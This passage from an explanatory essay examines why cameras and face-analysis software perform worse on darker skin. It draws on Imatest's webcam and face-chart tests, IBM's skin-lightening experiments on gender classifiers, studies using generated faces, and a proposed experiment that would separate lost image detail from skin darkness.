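Imatest, a Colorado company that tests cameras, has shown both results with real webcams. For *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face-Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones* (2024), Borek, Schwartz and Spooner used three webcams at their factory settings to film two mannequin heads, a dark-skinned one called Richard and a light-skinned one called Alexis. Each stood beside a chart of 24 colour patches in the same light, 250 lux, which is roughly the level in a living room or modest office.

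The first webcam did not use faces to set its exposure. It reproduced the colour chart about equally well in every scene, but left Richard severely underexposed and Alexis adequately exposed. A test that used only the chart would have missed this problem.

The other two webcams used face detection to set their exposure. This made Richard's features visible but left the rest of the scene too bright. With one of these cameras, the average colour error on the chart was 20 beside Richard and 3.5 beside Alexis, on a scale where a difference of 1 is barely visible and anything above 5 is obvious.

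In *Equity in Camera Technologies* (Borek, 2024), a summary for general readers, the lead researcher compares a $50 webcam of the first kind with a $300 one of the second. She rejects the argument that a well-exposed face justifies a spoiled background, because most cameras give light-skinned users a good picture of both. Her objection is fair for picture quality, but the brighter exposure clearly helps face detection as long as nobody else is in the picture. If a pale colleague sat behind Richard, the same exposure could remove detail from the colleague's face.

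The team also filmed ten printed faces, from very light to very dark, with the three webcams and three phones. On four of the six devices, the whole picture grew brighter as the face grew darker. The exceptions were the webcam that did not adjust for faces and a Google Pixel 6 Pro, which kept the scene's brightness steady and had the best overall results. Many newer phones adjust the face and background separately, which avoids some of the compromise between the two. Across the six devices, errors in both face and background tended to be larger for darker faces, and they varied more from one device to the next.

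These tests did not measure how often face detection fails, and they covered only a few devices. The team left scenes with several faces for later work, so it has not recreated the class photograph. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that many offices taking official portraits still used cameras that neither detected faces nor used them to set exposure, and they called for research on cameras that do both.

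### Face charts

A chart of plain colour patches cannot test a camera that changes its exposure when it detects a face, so Imatest developed printed charts with realistic faces. Imatest sells charts and mannequin heads, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that they work.

The first ten printed faces followed the colours of the Monk scale, and Borek (2025), in *Improving Image Equity*, found them yellower and much brighter than real skin. When a person stood beside the print that seemed the best match, an exposure that suited the person made the print look overexposed. The ten-face test of 2024 used these prints, so its dark faces may have been easier for cameras than real dark skin.

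In *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data*, presented in March 2026, Borek, Limbocker and Monk compared improved charts with living people. They photographed ten volunteers, chosen to cover the steps of the Monk scale, in 12 kinds of light. They then photographed a life-size print of each person in the same place and light. Most colour differences between person and print were below 5, which they consider acceptable. On two recent phones using automatic exposure, every difference was below 5.

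The prints matched real skin less well for darker skin, in uneven light and in the dimmest setting, which at 200 lux is still a reasonably lit room. Prints of the four darkest volunteers differed more from real skin as the exposure increased, partly because printers cannot produce colours that are both very dark and strongly saturated. In one patch at the edge of a face the difference reached 11.7. A flat sheet also lacks the shadows that a nose or cheekbone casts. The charts are therefore least reliable for dark faces in poor light, the case that matters most in a comparison with film.

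Imatest presents the charts as a successor to the Shirley card. Laboratories used the card only for printing, but a camera maker can use a face chart while designing the program that sets the exposure.

### A loop that film did not have

A camera that sets its exposure for a face has to find the face first, but it may need a better exposure to find it. Film photography didn't have this problem because the photographer could see the person in front of the lens. Similarly, the operator of Polaroid's identity camera found the face before pressing the button for more flash.

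In a simple example of how a camera can get stuck, the sensor has 3 electrons of read noise and the detector needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.

1. The camera sets its exposure by the whole room. Each pixel receives 27 photons from a light face and 10 from a dark one, which gives ratios of 4.5 and 2.3.
2. The detector finds the light face and misses the dark one. With no face to expose for, the camera keeps the same exposure, so the next frame is just as dark and the detector misses the face again.
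3. The dark-skinned sitter switches on a lamp that adds half as much light again. The count rises to 15 and the ratio to 3.1, so the detector finds the face. The camera then lengthens the exposure until the count reaches 27.
4. The sitter switches off the lamp. The count falls to 18 and the ratio to 3.5, still enough. The camera lengthens the exposure again and returns the count to 27.

The camera fails at the beginning and works at the end, although the room and the face are the same. It could have recorded the dark face well from the start if it had been given the face's location. This works only when the shutter can stay open longer. In a very dim room the camera can only amplify the signal, and finding the face then helps much less.

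Imatest's 2025 paper documents one half of this loop. A webcam set a noticeably higher exposure when Richard was in the scene than when the same scene had no face in it. It would presumably have kept the lower exposure if it had failed to detect him. The kiosk test documents the other half: older detectors missed dark-skinned people more often in ordinary pictures. Neither study measured how often a camera that adjusts exposure for faces misses a dark-skinned face and so leaves it underexposed.

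When a webcam sets its exposure from the faces it detects, the gap between skin tones should become more abrupt. In a bright room the camera finds both light and dark faces and exposes each correctly, so the difference in reflectance hardly matters. In a slightly darker room it still adjusts for the light face but misses the dark one and makes no adjustment. Software that receives the webcam's pictures, such as an exam program, may then have to look for the dark face in a frame exposed for the wall.

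A camera could break the loop by trying a brighter exposure every few seconds when it finds no face, though the picture would flicker. It could also use a detector that needs less light. The neural network in the kiosk test found faces that the older programs missed in the same pictures. In a webcam, the network would also improve the next picture, because the camera would adjust the exposure for each face the network found.

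## Changing only the brightness of the skin

Software can make errors on a dark face for at least two reasons. The camera may have recorded too little detail, as film did, or the software may handle dark skin badly even in a good picture. At IBM Research, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues tested the second possibility by changing the brightness of the skin in finished portraits (*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, 2018). Their program classified faces as male or female, the same task as in *Gender Shades*, so the study did not test face detection.

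### The IBM experiment

The team collected 1,204 sharp, evenly lit portraits of members of parliament from three European and three African countries. IBM's Watson software gave each a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 meant male. It classified 82.5% of the 212 darker-skinned women correctly, compared with 98.5% of the 296 lighter-skinned women and more than 99% of the men in both groups.

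The researchers then changed the women's skin and compared the scores:

1. They converted each picture so that every pixel had one value for luminance, or brightness, and two for colour. The colour values of skin were nearly the same in all the portraits, so almost all the difference between light and dark skin was in the luminance.
2. They used the colour values to find the skin pixels, and noted the most common luminance among them.
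3. They moved that value up or down by adding or subtracting a fixed amount of luminance, and left the colour values alone.
4. They ran Watson on the lightened or darkened versions of each portrait and averaged the scores.

Because some of the results looked unnatural, the team also used a second method, which reshapes the whole spread of brightness in the skin to match another person's. This method is slower, so they used only ten people as models.

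| Result | Darker-skinned women, lightened | Lighter-skinned women, darkened |
|---|---|---|
| Score changed by 0.1 or less, fixed shift | 86.6% | 96.3% |
| Score changed by 0.1 or less, matched spread | 76.6% | 92.1% |
| Classification changed, fixed shift | 5 became correct | 0 became wrong |
| Classification changed, matched spread | 9 became correct | 2 became wrong |

Watson had misclassified about 35 of the 212 women, and lightening their skin corrected five or nine of those errors, or between a seventh and a quarter. That would raise accuracy on darker-skinned women to 85% or 87% at most, still far below 98.5%. Most of the women whom Watson had wrongly classified as male had scores close to 1, and lightening their skin barely changed those scores.

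Muthukumar repeated the test with DEX, an open-source classifier, in *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2019). Lightening the skin corrected the classification of eight or ten of 177 darker-skinned women, depending on the method, or about a fifth to a quarter of the errors. Both methods moved the average score slightly towards female, so skin brightness probably has a small effect. The 2019 paper is also more cautious, and calls the results initial evidence that skin type alone does not cause the gap.

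### Hair, make-up and face shape

Hair length was an obvious possible explanation, since 29 of the 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. Watson classified 92% of the long-haired darker-skinned women correctly but only 75% of the short-haired ones, and short hair was more common among darker-skinned women (72%) than among lighter-skinned ones (46%). If short hair had been equally common in both groups, accuracy on darker-skinned women would have been about four points higher, roughly a quarter of the gap.

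The IBM team then trained new classifiers on pictures cropped to exclude the hair, but a large gap remained. With facial features extracted by Watson, accuracy was 66.3% for darker-skinned women and 80.6% for lighter-skinned women.

Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that the remaining causes are make-up and the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks. They looked for the smallest parts of a face from which a network could classify it as male or female. For women these were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. The network had learned from pictures of celebrities, who often wear make-up, and earlier measurements had found differences in facial structure between women of African and European descent.

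The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence against skin brightness. The researchers could not inspect Watson's internal workings, so they used a simpler network of their own. Their method shows which features are enough for a classification, not which ones cause errors. They did not test the effect of changing lips or removing make-up by comparing scores, as they had done with skin brightness.

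*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) gives some support to the claim about face shape. It sorted faces into two groups by the positions of facial landmarks, and 92% of the Black men and women fell into the same group. In a separate sorting of women only, 96.8% of the Black women fell into the same group. The paper suggests that Black women's similarity to Black men may explain the errors, but it doesn't rule out that the way skin reflects varying light also plays a role.

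### Dark skin and lost detail

If Watson had failed because the skin in the pictures was dark, lightening it should have corrected most of the errors, but it did not. This counts against using colour film to explain the gap in *Gender Shades*. However, lightening a finished picture cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

The reply is correct about cameras, because brightening a picture also multiplies its noise. In the earlier example with one sixteenth of the light, multiplying the dark face's brightness by four would make it as bright as the light face, but its signal-to-noise ratio would stay at 1.6, compared with 4.3 for the light face.

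The portraits were evenly lit, and film also recorded dark faces well in good light. If the portraits contained plenty of detail, lost detail cannot explain why Watson misclassified more than one in six of the darker-skinned women. The experiment therefore makes the loss of detail seen on film an unlikely cause of these errors, but doesn't rule it out as a cause of errors in dim rooms.

The fixed shift also differs from adding light. Suppose the eyes have a pixel value of 60 and the cheeks 100. In an ordinary picture file, two more stops of light would raise these to about 113 and 188, a difference of 75. Adding 88 to both also raises the cheeks to 188, but it raises the eyes to 148, so the difference remains 40. The formula in the 2018 paper adds the same amount to the whole picture, so it lightens the eyebrows and hair as well as the skin. Dark eyebrows would stand out more on a real light-skinned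 face.

A brighter pixel can mean lighter skin or more light, and software cannot easily tell which. *High-Fidelity 3D Digital Human Head Creation from RGB-D Selfies* (2020) reports this ambiguity as a limitation of its method. Muthukumar also acknowledges that the brightness experiments do not account for variations in lighting.

### Missed faces in good portraits

In a remark about preparing the portraits, the 2019 paper also reports that two older face detectors, from the software libraries OpenCV and Dlib, failed on 35 of the 212 darker-skinned women (16.5%) and 25 of the 296 lighter-skinned women (8.4%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It supports the first prediction, that detectors miss darker faces more often, but it appeared in good light, where the film example showed no loss of detail.

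Older detectors from the same libraries missed almost nobody in the enrolment photographs from the kiosk test, so such a gap does not always appear in good light. The portraits or the detectors' settings may have differed in some other way.

Muthukumar left the missed faces out of the experiment and did not report running the detectors on lightened versions of them. The fixed shift would have been a poor test because a Viola and Jones detector uses the differences between pixel values and their spread, and adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither unless some pixels reach the maximum value. The second method can change the contrast within a face, so it would have been more informative.

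Results for gender classification do not necessarily apply to other tasks. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) cites a study by Qiu and others in which pictures that caused gender errors were less likely to cause false matches but more likely to cause missed matches. Skin brightness may therefore affect a face detector even if it does not affect a gender classifier.

### Generated faces

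Image generators let researchers change the skin, hair and other features of synthetic faces. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. People then judged every picture, because the generator did not always produce the intended face.

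Balakrishnan and colleagues found that skin colour had a negligible effect on the errors of two gender classifiers, while hair length, age, facial hair and make-up mattered more. They argue that the effect attributed to dark skin in tests on the parliamentary portraits was due to short hair. This conflicts with the IBM team's finding that the gap remained when the pictures showed no hair, though the two teams tested different classifiers. Both teams agree that skin colour itself matters little.

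The generator had a fault that could have hidden an effect of skin tone. When it changed dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings, which may have helped the classifiers recognise them as women. The researchers noticed this only after people had labelled the pictures, so they could not correct for it.

In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) did find an effect. They used a generator to recreate 30,000 celebrity photographs, then made the skin lighter or darker without changing its hue. The table compares the accuracy of four gender classifiers on the recreated photographs before and after darkening.

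| Classifier | Women | Women, darkened | Men | Men, darkened | Everyone | Everyone, darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| Microsoft | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Clarifai | 95.3% | 93.0% | 85.9% | 92.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| FairFace | 99.5% | 98.2% | 92.9% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 97.6% |

Darkening the skin lowered accuracy on women by only 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, but this multiplied the error rate for women by 1.5 to 4. Lightening the skin lowered accuracy on men by 3.2 to 5.8 points. The classifiers evidently treat light skin as a sign that a face is female. They could have learned this from ordinary photographs, since women's faces were slightly brighter than men's in the police mugshots.

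Darkening the skin raised overall accuracy for all four classifiers, so lost detail cannot explain this pattern. Dark skin can therefore cause errors by itself, through an association the software has learned. Film has no equivalent error because it records an image without classifying the person's sex.

Face recognition experiments have usually changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of skin brightness. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tested three recognition programs on 10,200 generated faces and found that error rates were lowest for white faces. But they changed face shape and other racial features along with the skin, and they varied the direction of the light but not its level.

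### A rendered head

*Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) describes a more closely related experiment on face detection. The researchers placed a computer-generated head in a virtual room and varied its skin from Fitzpatrick type I to type VI, along with its wrinkles, its angle, and how far its mouth and eyes were open. They then ran face detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++ on the pictures.

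The missed faces tended to have darker skin and, to a lesser extent, more wrinkles. All the pictures showed the same head, so differences in bone structure cannot explain the result. The experiment points towards dark skin as a cause, but it did not vary light level or sensor noise, so it doesn't test whether the gap widens in dim light.

The paper gives no miss rates by skin type. The difference between skin types was clear in 1,000 pictures when a search program concentrated on settings likely to cause failures, but not in 1,000 with random settings. The head could turn as far as 145 degrees from the camera, where almost any detector would fail. Skin tone may have mattered mainly for faces that were already hard to detect.

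### How far to trust artificial faces

Geradts (2026) concludes in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* that generated faces reliably show the direction of a bias but not its size. Geradts tested recognition programs on faces from two generators, and the measured gap between groups was about half as large with the second. The first generator had made many non-white faces too alike, which makes false matches more likely.

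In other tasks, even the direction of an effect measured on generated faces can be wrong. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) examines programs that predict which pictures people will like. Changing skin lightness had a large effect on the programs' scores for generated faces, but a small effect in the opposite direction for real photographs. Rendered heads have a separate problem. The rendering process in *True to Tone?* (2026) reproduced darker skin with larger colour errors.

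### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied the light reaching a real camera and then measured how often a detector found the same faces. Doing so would separate lost detail from dark skin:

1. Researchers measure each volunteer's skin with a colour meter and photograph everyone with the same camera, lens and shutter time. They lower the light in steps, from 250 lux to 8 lux for example, and measure it at the face.
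2. They save the raw sensor data, before the camera reduces noise, adjusts tones or compresses the file.
3. They make two finished pictures from each raw file, one in which the face looks dark and one in which it looks bright, with the same processing otherwise.
4. People mark the faces, and several detectors search for them. The researchers record the detectors' scores as well as the misses, because scores can reveal small effects with fewer volunteers.

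This gives four kinds of picture:

| Light at capture | Face looks dark | Face looks bright |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | Detail lost | Detail lost |
| Enough | Detail kept | Detail kept |

If lost detail causes the misses, detectors will fail in the top row however bright the finished face looks. If dark pixels cause them, detectors will fail in the left column even when the camera recorded plenty of detail. If the portraits were as well exposed as they appeared, the IBM experiment compared only the two kinds of picture in the bottom row.

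Comparing people with different skin tones would test the film account more directly. Based on the averages in the skin archive, a dark-skinned face in 250 lux reflects about as much light to the camera as a light-skinned face in 95 lux. If a detector finds both equally often, the difference in reflected light is enough to explain the gap. If it still misses the dark-skinned face more often, the likely causes are the weaker contrast between facial features and dark skin, the shape of the face, or the detector's training.
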